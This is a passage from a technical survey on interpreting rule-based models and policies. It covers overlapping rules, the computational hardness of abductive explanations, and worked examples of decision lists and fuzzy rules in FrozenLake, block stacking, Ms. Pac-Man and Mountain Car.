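Siala and colleagues ran the tests on models from widely used software, with a limit of one hour per model. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, produced 127 decision sets with an average of 175 rules. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different outputs overlapped. In 180 rule sets from Boomer, 99% of such pairs overlapped. Boomer achieves its accuracy by adding up the contributions of many overlapping rules, so a reader can almost never quote one of its rules as a sufficient reason for a decision.

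These percentages count every overlap that the background knowledge permits, and in the experiments this knowledge covered only simple facts, such as that a length of 17 is not above 30. By this definition, two short rules about different features nearly always overlap, even if no real case matches both. The percentages therefore show how rarely one can *prove* from the rules that an antecedent is sufficient, not how often rules disagree in use.

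Redundant conditions were rare in the output of Orange and Boomer but common in decision trees. Each path through a tree works as a rule, and these rules don't overlap because every input follows exactly one path. Still, 175 of the 196 classification trees from the scikit-learn library had at least one globally redundant condition, and the analysis of the other 21 timed out. On average, 33% of the conditions in those 175 trees were redundant. The share was 10% for trees from Interpretable AI, whose software searches for optimal trees. The path through a tree is a correct explanation, but it is often longer than necessary.

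The last experiment tested Anchor, a tool that explains one prediction of any model with an IF-THEN rule estimated from a sample of inputs. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for four types of model on three datasets (income, reoffending and loan defaults). They found negative overlap in all twelve combinations, from 0.25% of pairs for a random forest on reoffending to 9.38% for logistic regression on loans. On the income data, 597 anchors for a neural network included 3,212 conflicting pairs. Since a model gives one output per input, at least one anchor in each conflicting pair must be wrong wherever both apply.

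### Why minimal explanations are hard to find

The rules in a decision list overlap by design, and finding an abductive explanation can take a great deal of computation. The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether there is any way to make a given formula true. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time as formulas grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

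Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show how to turn such a formula into a decision list. Take "(a or b) and (not a or c)". Each bracket becomes a rule that matches when the bracket is false:

1. IF not a and not b, THEN 0.
2. IF a and not c, THEN 0.
3. Otherwise 1.

The list outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true, so it can output 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. In any state that makes the first bracket false, the list outputs 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the abductive explanation for that output is the empty set, because the list outputs 0 in every state. If the formula is satisfiable, the explanation must contain at least one feature. A fast method for finding abductive explanations would therefore give a fast method for deciding satisfiability.

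Many proofs in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) rely on this link between explaining one decision and checking whether a model gives the same answer for every input. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use a slightly different problem, that of checking whether a given set of values guarantees an output. This check is already hard for decision lists.

Their result extends to decision sets, even when all the rules have the same consequent and only the default differs. In such a set, a matching antecedent is always sufficient, as with the eight lines of the tic-tac-toe classifier, but it is hard to work out which of its conditions could be dropped. For a single decision tree, by contrast, there are fast methods for finding an abductive explanation.

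### Solvers cope well with learned lists

A hardness proof concerns the worst cases, and learned lists may be much easier. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. They trained 360 decision lists with CN2 on splits of 72 datasets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had about 3.9 million clauses. For each of the 360 lists, the program found *every* abductive and contrastive explanation of every example in the dataset within 30 minutes on a laptop.

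Most examples had a single abductive explanation, though one dataset averaged 22.7 per example. It usually takes more features to guarantee an output (an abductive explanation) than to change it (a contrastive one). Abductive explanations averaged between 1 and 15.8 features, depending on the dataset, while contrastive ones never averaged more than 2.8.

### How much a reader has to check

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, measure the effort of explaining a decision by counting conditions. If rule j of a list fires, the *explanation size* is

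|A₁| + |A₂| + … + |Aⱼ| + 1

where |Aᵢ| is the number of conditions in rule i and the 1 stands for the output. The earlier rules count because a reader has to see why none of them fired. For rule 6 of the blood-pressure list the size is 12, counting a range such as "between 73.10 and 121.96" as two conditions. Read alone, the rule would have a size of 2.

In a decision set, the size is the average length of the matching rules if they agree. If they disagree, it is the sum of the averages for each output, and if no rule matches, it is the size of the whole set. The paper compares the smallest sets and lists that a solver could find, both for models that fit the training data perfectly and for *sparse* models, which give up some accuracy to be shorter:

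| Model | Average total size | Average explanation size |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect decision set | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Perfect decision list | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Sparse decision set | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Sparse decision list | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Among perfect models, the lists are less than half as long as the sets, but each explanation takes twice as much reading. The sparse lists are better on both measures, largely because they contain so little. A list with one single-condition rule and a default already has a total size of 3.

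Explanation size measures what a reader checks, which can be far more than an explanation has to contain. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) describes a way to explain a rule list's decision by hand. The reader takes the features in the rule that fired and, for each earlier rule with a different output, adds one feature whose value stops that rule from matching.

For a patient whose blood pressure has been steady at 80 mmHg, this gives three facts: the mean now, four minutes ago and ten minutes ago. The reading from four minutes ago excludes rules 1 and 5. Together, the three values guarantee a prediction of Normal, and none can be left out. The reader had to check a dozen items to find them.

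### Does hardness make a short list unreadable?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that decision lists do not deserve their reputation for being interpretable. They call a model comprehensible if a person can inspect it and find a set of features that is both sufficient for the output and irreducible. Their procedure always gives a sufficient set, but not always an irreducible one, as this shortened version of one of their examples shows:

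1. IF x₁, THEN 0.
2. IF x₂ and x₃, THEN 1.
3. IF not x₃, THEN 1.
4. Otherwise 0.

When x₁ is false and x₂ and x₃ are true, rule 2 fires, and the procedure returns all three features. But x₃ is unnecessary, because rule 3 gives the same output when x₃ is false. Rule 2's effective condition depends only on the rules above it, while a minimal explanation can also depend on the rules below it.

Without the procedure, it is easy to misjudge even which feature values are sufficient for an output. In another of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples, with six rules and a default, the rule that fires tests x₂, x₄ and x₆. Those three values do not guarantee the output, but the values of x₃, x₄ and x₆ do. They also prove that it is hard in general to decide whether any change to the features would alter a list's output, and conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer such questions by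 inspection. Ordyniak and colleagues show that lists stay hard to explain even when every rule is short, with no more than a fixed number of conditions.

A hardness theorem, however, describes how the work grows as lists get longer, so it doesn't show that a list of five rules is hard to explain. The construction above needs a rule for every bracket, so a difficult formula produces a long list. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of rules, the time needed to find an explanation grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, however many features there are. Questions about small changes are also manageable. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are only 1,350 ways to change one, two or three of them, and a computer can try them all.

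Irreducibility is also a demanding standard. An unnecessary fact only lengthens an explanation, while a missing fact can lead someone who relies on the explanation to make a wrong prediction. The manual procedure protects against missing facts and takes one pass through the rules above the one that fired.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that short lists are unreadable. The small examples are better evidence for that view because they show plausible mistakes in lists of only a few rules, but it would take studies of people to find out how often readers make them. The solver experiments don't settle whether short lists are readable either, because Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out methods that produce sparse lists, which people would be most likely to read, on the grounds that the results were too small to be interesting.

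For long lists, the hardness result matters most when a reader wants to know whether a policy can *ever* take a certain action. This is the satisfiability problem, and accepting longer explanations does not make it easier. A reader who needs the answer for a list of hundreds of rules should use a solver.

### When a policy visits only some states

The guarantee in an abductive explanation covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study a definition that covers only possible states:

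for every possible state x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

The definition is meant for classifiers, where an impossible case might be a pregnant man. It also fits a policy if a "possible" state is one the agent can reach while following the policy.

Explanations can then become shorter. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraints. Suppose the warehouse robot's route never takes it near a parcel when its battery is low. "A parcel is within reach" then guarantees that the robot picks the parcel up, so the parcel rule can be read alone. Adding the same restriction to the background knowledge B in Siala and colleagues' tests removes any negative overlap that occurs only in unreachable states.

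This kind of guarantee depends on both how the agent moves and how its rules combine. If someone puts a shelf of parcels beside the charger, the robot will meet parcels with a low battery, and the explanation will fail even though no rule has changed. Editing the default rule so that the robot takes a different route could have the same effect. In a decision list, a lower rule can change which states a higher rule is ever tested on, even though it cannot change the higher rule's effective condition.

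Restricting the states also allows explanations that are true but unhelpful. Suppose the robot drives to the charger whenever its battery is low, and a green light is always on when the battery is fine. Then "the light is off" guarantees that the battery is low, and therefore that the robot drives to the charger, although no rule mentions the light. Cooper and Amgoud show that the number of such explanations can grow rapidly. In one of their examples, a classifier copies one feature, and a constraint ties that feature to how many of the others are 1. With eleven features, a decision can have 252 superfluous explanations besides the obvious one.

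The proposed remedy compares explanations by their *coverage*, the set of possible states to which an explanation applies. It discards an explanation if another covers all the same states and more. If the light sometimes stays on when the battery is low, "the battery is low" covers more states than "the light is off", so only the battery explanation is kept.

Finding explanations under constraints is considerably harder than finding ordinary ones, and a policy's set of reachable states is often unknown. Cooper and Amgoud also consider computing explanations from a sample of possible states, which for a policy could be the states recorded during its episodes. This takes much less computation, but the explanations may no longer be consistent with one another. The conflicting anchors are an example of this problem, since Anchor also works from samples.

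## Policies for discrete control, taken apart

In FrozenLake, a standard reinforcement learning test, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole in the ice. Bishop and colleagues ran three rule-based systems on it, each with its own inference procedure, so the game is well suited to studying what the procedure adds to the rules.

The lake is a square grid, and each cell is ice, a hole or the goal. The agent observes its column and row and moves up, down, left or right. It has a fixed probability of slipping, which moves it at right angles to the direction it chose. Falling into a hole or reaching the goal ends the episode, and only the goal brings a reward. Bishop and colleagues used grids of 4, 8 and 12 cells a side and slip probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, twelve environments in all. Their tests start the agent from every ice cell, so a reader cannot ignore any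 of them as unreachable.

Because the agent can slip, a rule that sends it into a wall may be a good one. Suppose the agent is on the top row with a hole directly below it. If it moves left or right, it may slip down into the hole. If it moves up into the edge of the grid, it either stays put or slips sideways, and is safe.

In all three systems, an antecedent is a rectangle, meaning a range of columns and a range of rows. The systems differ in how they choose between matching rules:

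| System | Type | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPL-DL | Pittsburgh | that of the first matching rule |
| PPL-ST | Pittsburgh | that of the strongest matching rule (predicted payoff minus its standard deviation) |
| XCS | Michigan | the one with the highest average predicted payoff, weighted by the fitness of the rules |

The strength formula comes from SAMUEL, the flight-simulator system by Grefenstette and colleagues. Each SAMUEL rule stores a single payoff estimate. A single estimate makes sense if the agent observes its surroundings relative to itself, because a rule then tends to apply at a certain distance from the reward. A FrozenLake rule, however, can cover cells both near the goal and far from it, so Bishop and colleagues made the predicted payoff a linear function of the column and row.

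### Four rules on a small lake

Bishop and colleagues published rule counts and maps of how the rules overlap, but none of the evolved rules. The following decision list is therefore a constructed example. It numbers columns from the left and rows from the top, both starting at 0:

1. IF the column is 2 and the row is 0 to 2, THEN go down.
2. IF the row is 2 or 3, THEN go right.
3. IF the column is 0, THEN go down.
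4. IF the row is 0, THEN go left.

The table shows the lake and what the agent does in each cell, with the number of the deciding rule in brackets:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | down (3) | left (4) | down (1) | left (4) |
| **Row 1** | down (3) | hole | down (1) | hole |
| **Row 2** | right (2) | right (2) | down (1) | hole |
| **Row 3** | hole | right (2) | right (2) | goal |

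If the ice isn't slippery, the agent reaches the goal from all eleven ice cells, and takes the shortest route from ten of them. But two of the rules would each send the agent into a hole if an earlier rule didn't apply first. Rule 2 matches the cell in column 2 of row 2, where going right leads into a hole, but rule 1 applies first. Rule 3 matches the cell in column 0 of row 2, where going down leads into another hole, but rule 2 applies first.

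Deleting rule 1 causes failures beyond its three cells. An agent that starts in the top left corner now also falls into a hole, because its route passes through column 2 of row 2. No rule matches in column 2 of row 1. The agent still reaches the goal from only two of the eleven ice cells, both in the bottom row.

PPL-ST could have trouble even with all four rules. After each episode, it updates only the matching rules that proposed the action taken. If the agent has so far moved as in the table, rule 2 has acted in four cells, one to four moves from the goal. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, its payoffs range from 0.86 to 1. A linear fit to these payoffs predicts about 0.95 for column 2 of row 2, although going right from there earns nothing. Rule 1 also predicts about 0.95 in that cell, so a tiny error in either estimate could send the agent into the hole.

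If that happens, the estimate for rule 2 also falls in the other cells the rule covers, because one linear function produces the estimates for all of them. In column 0 of row 2, rule 2's estimate was only slightly higher than rule 3's, so the agent may now move down from that cell and fall into the other hole. A bad move in one cell can therefore change the action in another without changing any rule's antecedent.

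XCS is less likely to make this mistake because it explores other actions during training. It would sometimes go right from the dangerous cell and record a payoff of zero. A rule that covered both this cell and the safe ones would then predict badly and lose fitness. Narrower rules would tend to replace it, which protects the agent but requires many rules.

### What the rule counts measure

Bishop and colleagues ran each system 30 times in each environment and measured performance as a share of the best possible return. PPL-ST did about as well as PPL-DL on the smallest grid and better on the other two. It beat XCS in six environments, tied in two and lost in four. It beat XCS on all three grids when the slip probability was 0.5, but not on the largest grid at 0.1 or 0.3. They rejected their hypothesis that PPL-ST would win consistently as the tasks got harder.

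The comparison gave each system the same number of breeding steps, but on the largest slippery grids PPL-ST used orders of magnitude more episodes than XCS. Some of PPL-ST's advantage may come from this extra experience.

The difference in the number of rules is much clearer. These are the averages at a slip probability of 0.3, where a rule counts as "behind the policy" if, in at least one cell, it matches and proposes the action that the policy takes:

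| Grid | Ice cells | XCS, all rules | XCS, behind the policy | PPL-ST, all rules | PPL-ST, behind the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 11 | 194.9 | 83.4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 8×8 | 53 | 615.7 | 272.2 | 21 | 18.4 |
| 12×12 | 114 | 1,458.9 | 697.6 | 42 | 35.2 |

Anyone could write out the whole policy by drawing an arrow in each ice cell, so the number of ice cells is a useful baseline for the number of rules. XCS uses five to eight times as many rules as there would be arrows. The arrows are better for someone who only wants to know what the agent does on these small grids. PPL-ST uses fewer rules than there would be arrows, and the reduction grows with the size of the grid.

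PPL-ST's totals are small, however, partly because the researchers fixed the size of every rule set at 7, 21 or 42. *BASIL* (2025), which evolves decision lists with a default rule, also lets the user set the number of rules, and presents this as control over a policy's complexity. This controls the list's length, but rules in a short list can still conflict. In the constructed list above, which has only four rules, four of the six pairs overlap on some ice cell and propose different actions there.

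On the 8×8 grid, PPL-ST's 18.4 rules are a complete policy, but XCS's 272.2 may not be. Deleting every rule that isn't behind the policy changes nothing in PPL-ST, because the winning rules all remain and the deletions can only weaken competing rules. In XCS, the same deletions can change the action. In the earlier example, XCS turns right only because a rule that predicts 0.2 for turning left lowers the average for that action. If that rule isn't behind the policy in any other state, the deletions will remove it, and XCS will then turn left.

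Bishop and colleagues also mapped how many rules support the chosen action in each cell, and found far more in XCS than in PPL-ST. This number measures redundancy. A reader who wants to find where a particular rule determines the action also needs to know about the rules that support other actions, and neither the maps nor the counts show those.

They also caution that a rectangular rule needs a range for every feature, so it is easy to read with two features but not with fifty.

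### Concepts defined by other rules

The FrozenLake rules compete with one another, but each antecedent refers directly to the grid. Rules in logic-based policies can also use *invented predicates*, which are intermediate concepts that the learning algorithm has created. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists logic-based policies and fuzzy rules as the two main ways of writing a policy as rules.

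The block-stacking policy that Jiang and Luo published in 2019 has four of them. The agent has to stack four blocks into one column, and a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The learned rules come to this:

| Predicate | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pred1(X, Y) | X is on something, and Y is clear | X is a block, and Y is clear |
| pred2(X) | X is on the floor | X is on the floor |
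| pred3(X) | X is on some Y, and pred1(Y, X) | X is the top of a column at least two blocks high |
| pred4(X, Y) | pred2(X), and pred1(Y, X) | X is clear and on the floor, and Y is a block |
| move(X, Y) | pred3(Y), and pred4(X, Y) | move a clear block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high |

Jiang and Luo could find no meaningful interpretation of pred1, which joins two unrelated facts. The definition of pred3 needs pred1 for both facts, while pred4 needs it only for the one about being clear, since pred3 already ensures that Y is a block. Editing pred1 to make it more sensible would also change pred3, pred4 and the policy.

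Unfolding the definitions also shows that the move rule doesn't apply to the state where training starts. All four blocks are on the floor, so no column is two blocks high. When the rules give the actions a total support of less than 1, the system spreads the remainder evenly over all 25 possible actions. The first move is therefore random, a flaw that Jiang and Luo point out.

The rules also have confidence values, between 0.90 and 0.97 in this policy. In the kind of logic system this work builds on, confidences multiply along a chain of definitions, so the move itself gets a confidence of only about 0.72. When one block is left on the floor, the remaining 0.28 goes to random actions.

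A rough calculation suggests that these two effects explain nearly all of the policy's shortfall. Its average reward is 0.910 out of a possible 0.940, and each move reduces the reward by 0.02, so it wastes about 1.5 moves. Twelve of the 25 random actions put one block on another, so the policy wastes about 1.1 moves on average in the opening. It wastes another 0.4 at the end because of its low confidence there.

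In Jiang and Luo's cliff-walking task, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the bottom right corner without stepping off the cliff between them. In plain words, the learned rules are:

- Go right unless in the bottom row (confidence 0.990).
- Go down in the last column (two versions, 0.561 and 0.411).
- Go up in the bottom row (0.982).
- Go left if the column number is its own successor (0.653).

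The rule for going left never applies because it requires a number to be its own successor. Jiang and Luo interpret this as the agent having learned not to go left. One version of the rule for going down uses an invented predicate that means only "X is the agent's column" and adds nothing to the rule.

The rules for going right and down conflict in the last column. The system picks between them at random in proportion to their support, which is roughly equal, so the agent walks into the wall about half the time. This lowers the reward only slightly in training, where the route includes only one such cell and the policy earns 0.862 out of a possible 0.880. When the agent starts from the top right corner, it has to go down four times and earns 0.809 out of a possible 0.920, which means it wastes five or six moves.

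Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, avoid invented predicates. Their rules refer only to what the agent observes and to background facts. For the task of placing one particular block on another, their system learned two rules:

1. IF X is clear and X is on Z, THEN move X to the floor.
2. IF X and Y are both clear and the goal is to have X on Y, THEN move X onto Y.

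A reader can understand these rules without looking up other definitions, but needs to know that different letters must stand for different things. Z therefore cannot be the floor, so the unstacking rule applies only to blocks that are on other blocks.

Hazra and De Raedt also trained Jiang and Luo's system on this task. It learned a placing rule that doesn't check whether the target block, Y, is clear, so it fails when Y is buried. When they changed which block had to go on which, their own rules earned an average return of 0.96, and Jiang and Luo's system earned 0.45.

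The two rules still depend on each other. Hazra and De Raedt explain that the unstacking rule applies while either goal block is covered, and the placing rule applies once both are clear. But the unstacking rule doesn't include the condition that a goal block is covered. Suppose the goal is to put block a on block b, and a is currently on block c, with both a and b clear. Both rules match. One would move a to the floor, and the other would move it onto b. The system scores each rule by the learned weights of its conditions, so the choice depends on numbers that are not part of the written rules.

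Their traffic-light policy has no such conflict. Its rule turns the light green for the lane with the most traffic. A sensor compares the lanes and identifies that one for the agent, so the rule can apply to only one light and is easy to understand on its own.

In some systems, the rules are only part of the policy. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) extracts logical rules from a model that learns which relations between objects to attend to. A neural network then turns the results of this reasoning into a value for each action. Someone who has only the extracted rules lacks the inference procedure, so they cannot work out which action the policy will choose.

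### Rules that switch behaviours on and off

In *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2007), the rules in the Ms. Pac-Man policies switch behaviours such as "flee from the nearest ghost" on and off, rather than choosing a move directly. Several behaviours can be on at once. The one with the highest priority determines the direction, and the others break ties.

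In this game, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Eating one of four power dots turns the ghosts blue for 15 seconds, during which the player can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600 points. Szita and Lőrincz wrote 42 candidate rules and let an algorithm choose among them. It drew 1,000 random policies, tried each in three games, made the rules in the best 50 more likely to appear in the next draw, and repeated this 50 times. The best policy it found has six rules:

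| Priority | IF | THEN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ghost is less than 3 steps away | switch on "flee from the nearest ghost" |
| 1 | the agent can beat the ghosts to a junction by more than 3 steps | switch off "flee from the nearest ghost" |
| 2 | no ghost is blue | switch on "go to the nearest power dot" |
| 2 | a ghost is blue | switch on "chase the nearest blue ghost" |
| 2 | few ghosts are around and a power dot is less than 5 steps away | switch on "move away from the power dot" |
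| 3 | always | switch on "go to the centre of the dots" |

This policy averaged 9,480 points over 50 games. Policies from ten training runs averaged 8,186, a policy the researchers wrote by hand scored 7,547, and five people with some experience of such games scored 8,064.

In FrozenLake, other rules can only shrink the set of states in which a rule decides. Here a rule can also affect what happens outside its stated condition. The first rule matches only when a ghost is less than 3 steps away, but the agent keeps fleeing after the ghost is no longer that close, until a safe junction triggers the second rule. To know what the agent will do, a reader needs to know which behaviours are already on, which depends on earlier events in the game.

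The effect of a consequent can depend on other rules too. Switching on a behaviour replaces any other behaviour with the same priority, so when a ghost turns blue, the rule for chasing it also stops the agent from heading for another power dot. This helps because eating a second power dot would reset the reward for the next ghost to 200 points. The rule doesn't mention power dots, and it would lose this effect if it had a different priority.

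It is even unclear which of the six rules are active. Szita and Lőrincz write that the agent carries out only the first rule that matches. But one of the two middle rules always matches, because either some ghost is blue or none is, so the last two rules could never take effect. Yet the paper's account of how the agent plays includes the last rule. The program must have worked differently, perhaps by applying every matching rule or by skipping rules that would change nothing.

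The difference matters when the agent is close to a power dot, no ghost is blue and few ghosts are around:

- If the agent stops at the first match, it goes to the power dot.
- If it applies every matching rule in order, "move away" replaces "go to", and it moves away.
- If it skips rules that would change nothing, the two behaviours keep replacing each other, and it hovers near the power dot.

So the same six printed rules could describe three different ways of playing.

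Szita and Lőrincz also built policies from randomly generated rules. These policies averaged 6,382 points, and the best scored 7,199. One rule in the best policy switches on "go to the nearest power dot" if "go to the nearest dot" and "go to the ghost-free area" are both off. This condition, which seems to limit the rule to special circumstances, is always true because no rule in the policy switches either behaviour on. A reader can discover this only by checking what all the other rules switch on, and adding a rule that switches on "go to the nearest dot" would make the condition matter.

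The algorithm did remove some useless rules, because it slightly lowered every rule's probability of being included at each round. A more direct approach is to try each deletion. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify rules taken from decision trees this way, rerunning the policy to see how each proposed edit affects the return. This test automatically accounts for the other rules, but only in the situations that come up during the runs.

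In another experiment, Szita and Lőrincz allowed only one behaviour to be on at a time. The best policy then had two rules: if a ghost is blue, chase it, and if no ghost is blue, go to the nearest power dot. Exactly one of these conditions is true at any moment, so a reader can interpret each rule correctly on its own, in either order. This policy never flees from a ghost, and it averaged 6,041 points, about a third less than the six-rule policy.

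## Policies for continuous control, taken apart

A FrozenLake agent is always in one of a limited number of cells, but many control tasks involve continuous quantities such as speed and angle. An ordinary rule must split these at a threshold, so two almost identical states can get opposite actions. Fuzzy rules avoid this by letting a state satisfy an antecedent to some degree.

### Fuzzy sets and firing strength

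A *fuzzy set* gives every value of a feature a *membership* from 0 to 1. In Mountain Car, the car's velocity runs from −0.07 (fast to the left) to 0.07 (fast to the right). The best policy that Bishop and colleagues evolved for this task divides that range into four fuzzy sets: Very Low, Low, High and Very High. Membership in each set is 1 at the set's peak and falls in a straight line to 0 at the peak of the neighbouring set. In the two outer sets, membership stays at 1 from the peak to the end of the range. A velocity between two peaks belongs to both sets, for example 0.7 to Low and 0.3 to High, and its memberships add up to 1.

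A rule's *firing strength* combines the memberships in its antecedent. Bishop and colleagues take the smallest value for "and" and the largest for "or". If the position is Left to degree 0.6 and the velocity is Low to degree 0.7, a rule that requires both fires with strength 0.6. Each action a then gets the score

g(a) = (sum of τᵢ over the rules that propose a) / (sum of τᵢ over all rules)

where τᵢ is the firing strength of rule i. The policy takes the action with the highest score. This is a weighted vote, as with ordinary rules, except that a rule's weight changes from state to state.

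### Three rules for a car in a valley

In this version of Mountain Car there are only two actions, pushing left and pushing right, so the state is continuous but the action is not. The best policy has three rules:

- **A.** IF the position is Left and the velocity is Low, THEN push left.
- **B.** IF the position is Far Left, Left or Far Right and the velocity is High, THEN push right.
- **C.** IF the position is Right and the velocity is Very High, THEN push right.

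The velocity names are easy to misread because they describe direction as well as speed. The range runs from negative to positive, so "Low" peaks at a moderate speed to the left and "Very Low" at a high speed to the left. A car at rest is partly Low and partly High. "Left" covers the second quarter of the track, which includes the valley floor. Rule A therefore pushes left when the car is near the bottom of the valley and already rolling left.

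Bishop and colleagues' system, Fuzzy MoCoCo, evolves a population of fuzzy sets alongside a population of rules, and scores each individual by the best partnership it took part in. Each rule therefore depends on the fuzzy sets that define its words as well as on the other rules. The system also looks for the best return at each level of complexity, measured by the number of combinations of fuzzy sets that have an action. Rule B counts as three combinations because it lists three positions, so the policy has a complexity of 5.

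Over 30 runs, returns improved as complexity rose to 5, but more complex policies did no better. The best policy from any run had three rules and a return of −96.17, meaning the car needed about 96 steps to get out. Bishop and colleagues also calculated a nearly optimal policy on a grid of a thousand positions by a thousand velocities. Its return was −96 after rounding up, so the three rules may be as good as a table with a million entries. However, they scored every policy on the same 30 starting positions throughout evolution and reported no test on new ones.

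### When the policy pushes left

Both scores have the same denominator, so, apart from ties, the policy pushes left exactly when

τ_A > τ_B + τ_C

Rule A fires only if the velocity has some membership in Low, and rule C only if it has some in Very High. These sets are not neighbours, so no velocity belongs to both, and the two rules never fire together. Rule A therefore only has to outweigh rule B. Deleting rule C would not reverse any push, but it would leave the policy without an action when the car is climbing the right slope so fast that it matches no other rule.

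The memberships in this table are invented, but they follow the way Bishop and colleagues construct their sets:

| Position | Velocity | A | B | C | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1.0 | Very Low 0.9, Low 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| Left 0.3, Right 0.7 | Low 0.8, High 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | left |
| Far Left 0.7, Left 0.3 | Low 0.6, High 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | right |
| Left 0.2, Right 0.8 | High 0.1, Very High 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | right |

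In the first row, rule A matches only to degree 0.1, but it alone determines the action because no other rule fires. Only a rule's firing strength relative to the other rules matters, so a low firing strength does not imply a weak push or a doubtful decision. In the second row, rule A wins although the position is mostly Right, which its antecedent does not mention.

A and B overlap negatively even though one requires a Low velocity and the other a High one, because a velocity can be partly both. Fuzzy MoCoCo allows each combination of fuzzy sets at most one action to prevent contradictory rules, but this doesn't prevent the overlap. On the right slope, the two rules can even tie. When the position is Left 0.2 and Right 0.8 and the velocity is halfway between Low and High, both fire with strength 0.2, and the formula doesn't determine which way to push.

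Overlap also makes it risky to merge rules. Fuzzy MoCoCo obtained rule B by merging three rules, one for each position. If the positions had sharp boundaries, the merger would change nothing. But suppose a car's position is Far Left and Left to degree 0.5 each, and its velocity is Low to degree 0.6 and High to degree 0.4. Rule A fires with strength 0.5 and the merged rule B with 0.4, so the policy pushes left. If B were still three rules, two of them would fire with strength 0.4 each, and their total of 0.8 would push the car right.

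### Eleven combinations without a rule

Four positions and four velocities make 16 combinations, and the policy has an action for only five of them:

| | Far Left | Left | Right | Far Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very High** | none | none | right (C) | none |
| **High** | right (B) | right (B) | none | right (B) |
| **Low** | none | left (A) | none | none |
| **Very Low** | none | none | none | none |

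The other eleven combinations have no rule. Because the sets overlap, a state near one of them often belongs partly to a combination that has a rule, and that rule alone then determines the action. If the sets had sharp boundaries, all eleven would be coverage gaps.

This means that rule B's omission of the steep part of the right slope changes almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues explain that the omission is deliberate, because a car there at moderate speed does not have enough momentum to reach the goal by pushing right. But if the position is Right 0.9 and Left 0.1 and the velocity is fully High, rule B fires with strength 0.1 and no other rule fires, so the policy still pushes right. The same happens on the other side of the peak of Right, where Right overlaps with Far Right, so only a car exactly at the peak gets no action.

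Other gaps are real. No rule uses Very Low, so a car rolling left at or beyond the peak speed of that set matches no rule at any position. A car on the upper right slope that is rolling back faster than the peak of Low also matches no rule. A policy that reaches such a state scores −200, the worst possible result, so the score of −96.17 proves that none of the 30 test episodes entered a gap. Those episodes all began with the car at rest near the valley floor. Anyone who starts the car elsewhere or uses the policy on a steeper hill would have to check the gaps again.

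### A rule that drives away from the goal

The goal is at the top of the right slope, but rule A pushes the car left. Each step lowers the score by one point, so the rule appears to waste time. It is useful only because rule B takes over later. The car climbs the left slope, slows down, and comes back with more speed than its engine could have given it from rest. If B also pushed left, A would still push left in the same states, but those pushes would not help the car reach the goal.

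This dependence is different from the competition between rules for a single state. A rule's effective condition identifies the states where it determines the action, but the reason for that action may be what other rules do twenty steps later.

Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a simple strategy for Mountain Car, accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. Near the valley floor, rules A and B do roughly this. A better strategy stops pushing left while the car is still climbing the left slope, because gaining the extra height takes more time than it saves. Hein and colleagues found a policy of two fuzzy rules that does so. The three-rule policy can do it too. In the third row of the table of invented memberships, the car is still rolling left when the policy starts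 pushing it right, if the peaks of Low and High are equally far from zero. None of the three rules describes this early switch, which results from A weakening and B strengthening along the slope.

### Rules that blend into one force

The policies that Hein and colleagues built output a number, such as a force, instead of picking one of two pushes. Their fuzzy sets are bell curves, and a rule's firing strength is the product of one curve for each feature:

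m(s) = exp(−(c₁ − s₁)² / 2σ₁²) × exp(−(c₂ − s₂)² / 2σ₂²) × …

Here s₁, s₂, … are the features of the state, c is the centre of a curve and σ its width. The consequent of rule i is a number oᵢ, and the policy averages these numbers in proportion to firing strength:

action = tanh(α × (m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …))

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and α sets how steeply it responds. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every rule matches every state to some degree. This removes coverage gaps, but it also means no state belongs to one rule alone, so the useful measure is a rule's share of the total firing strength.

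In cart-pole balancing, the policy pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. Two invented rules for this task use only the pole's angle. One is centred on a lean of 0.2 radians to the right and has the output +1, a push to the right. The other is centred on a lean of 0.2 radians to the left and has the output −1, a push to the left. Both have a width of 0.2, α is 1, and the largest possible force is 10 newtons.

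When the pole leans 0.1 to the right, the rules fire with strengths 0.88 and 0.32. The weighted average of their outputs is 0.46, which gives a force of 4.3 newtons to the right, a force that neither rule gives on its own. When the pole leans 0.6 to the right, the first rule fires with a strength of only 0.14, but the second rule's strength is close to zero, so the first accounts for more than 99% of the total strength.

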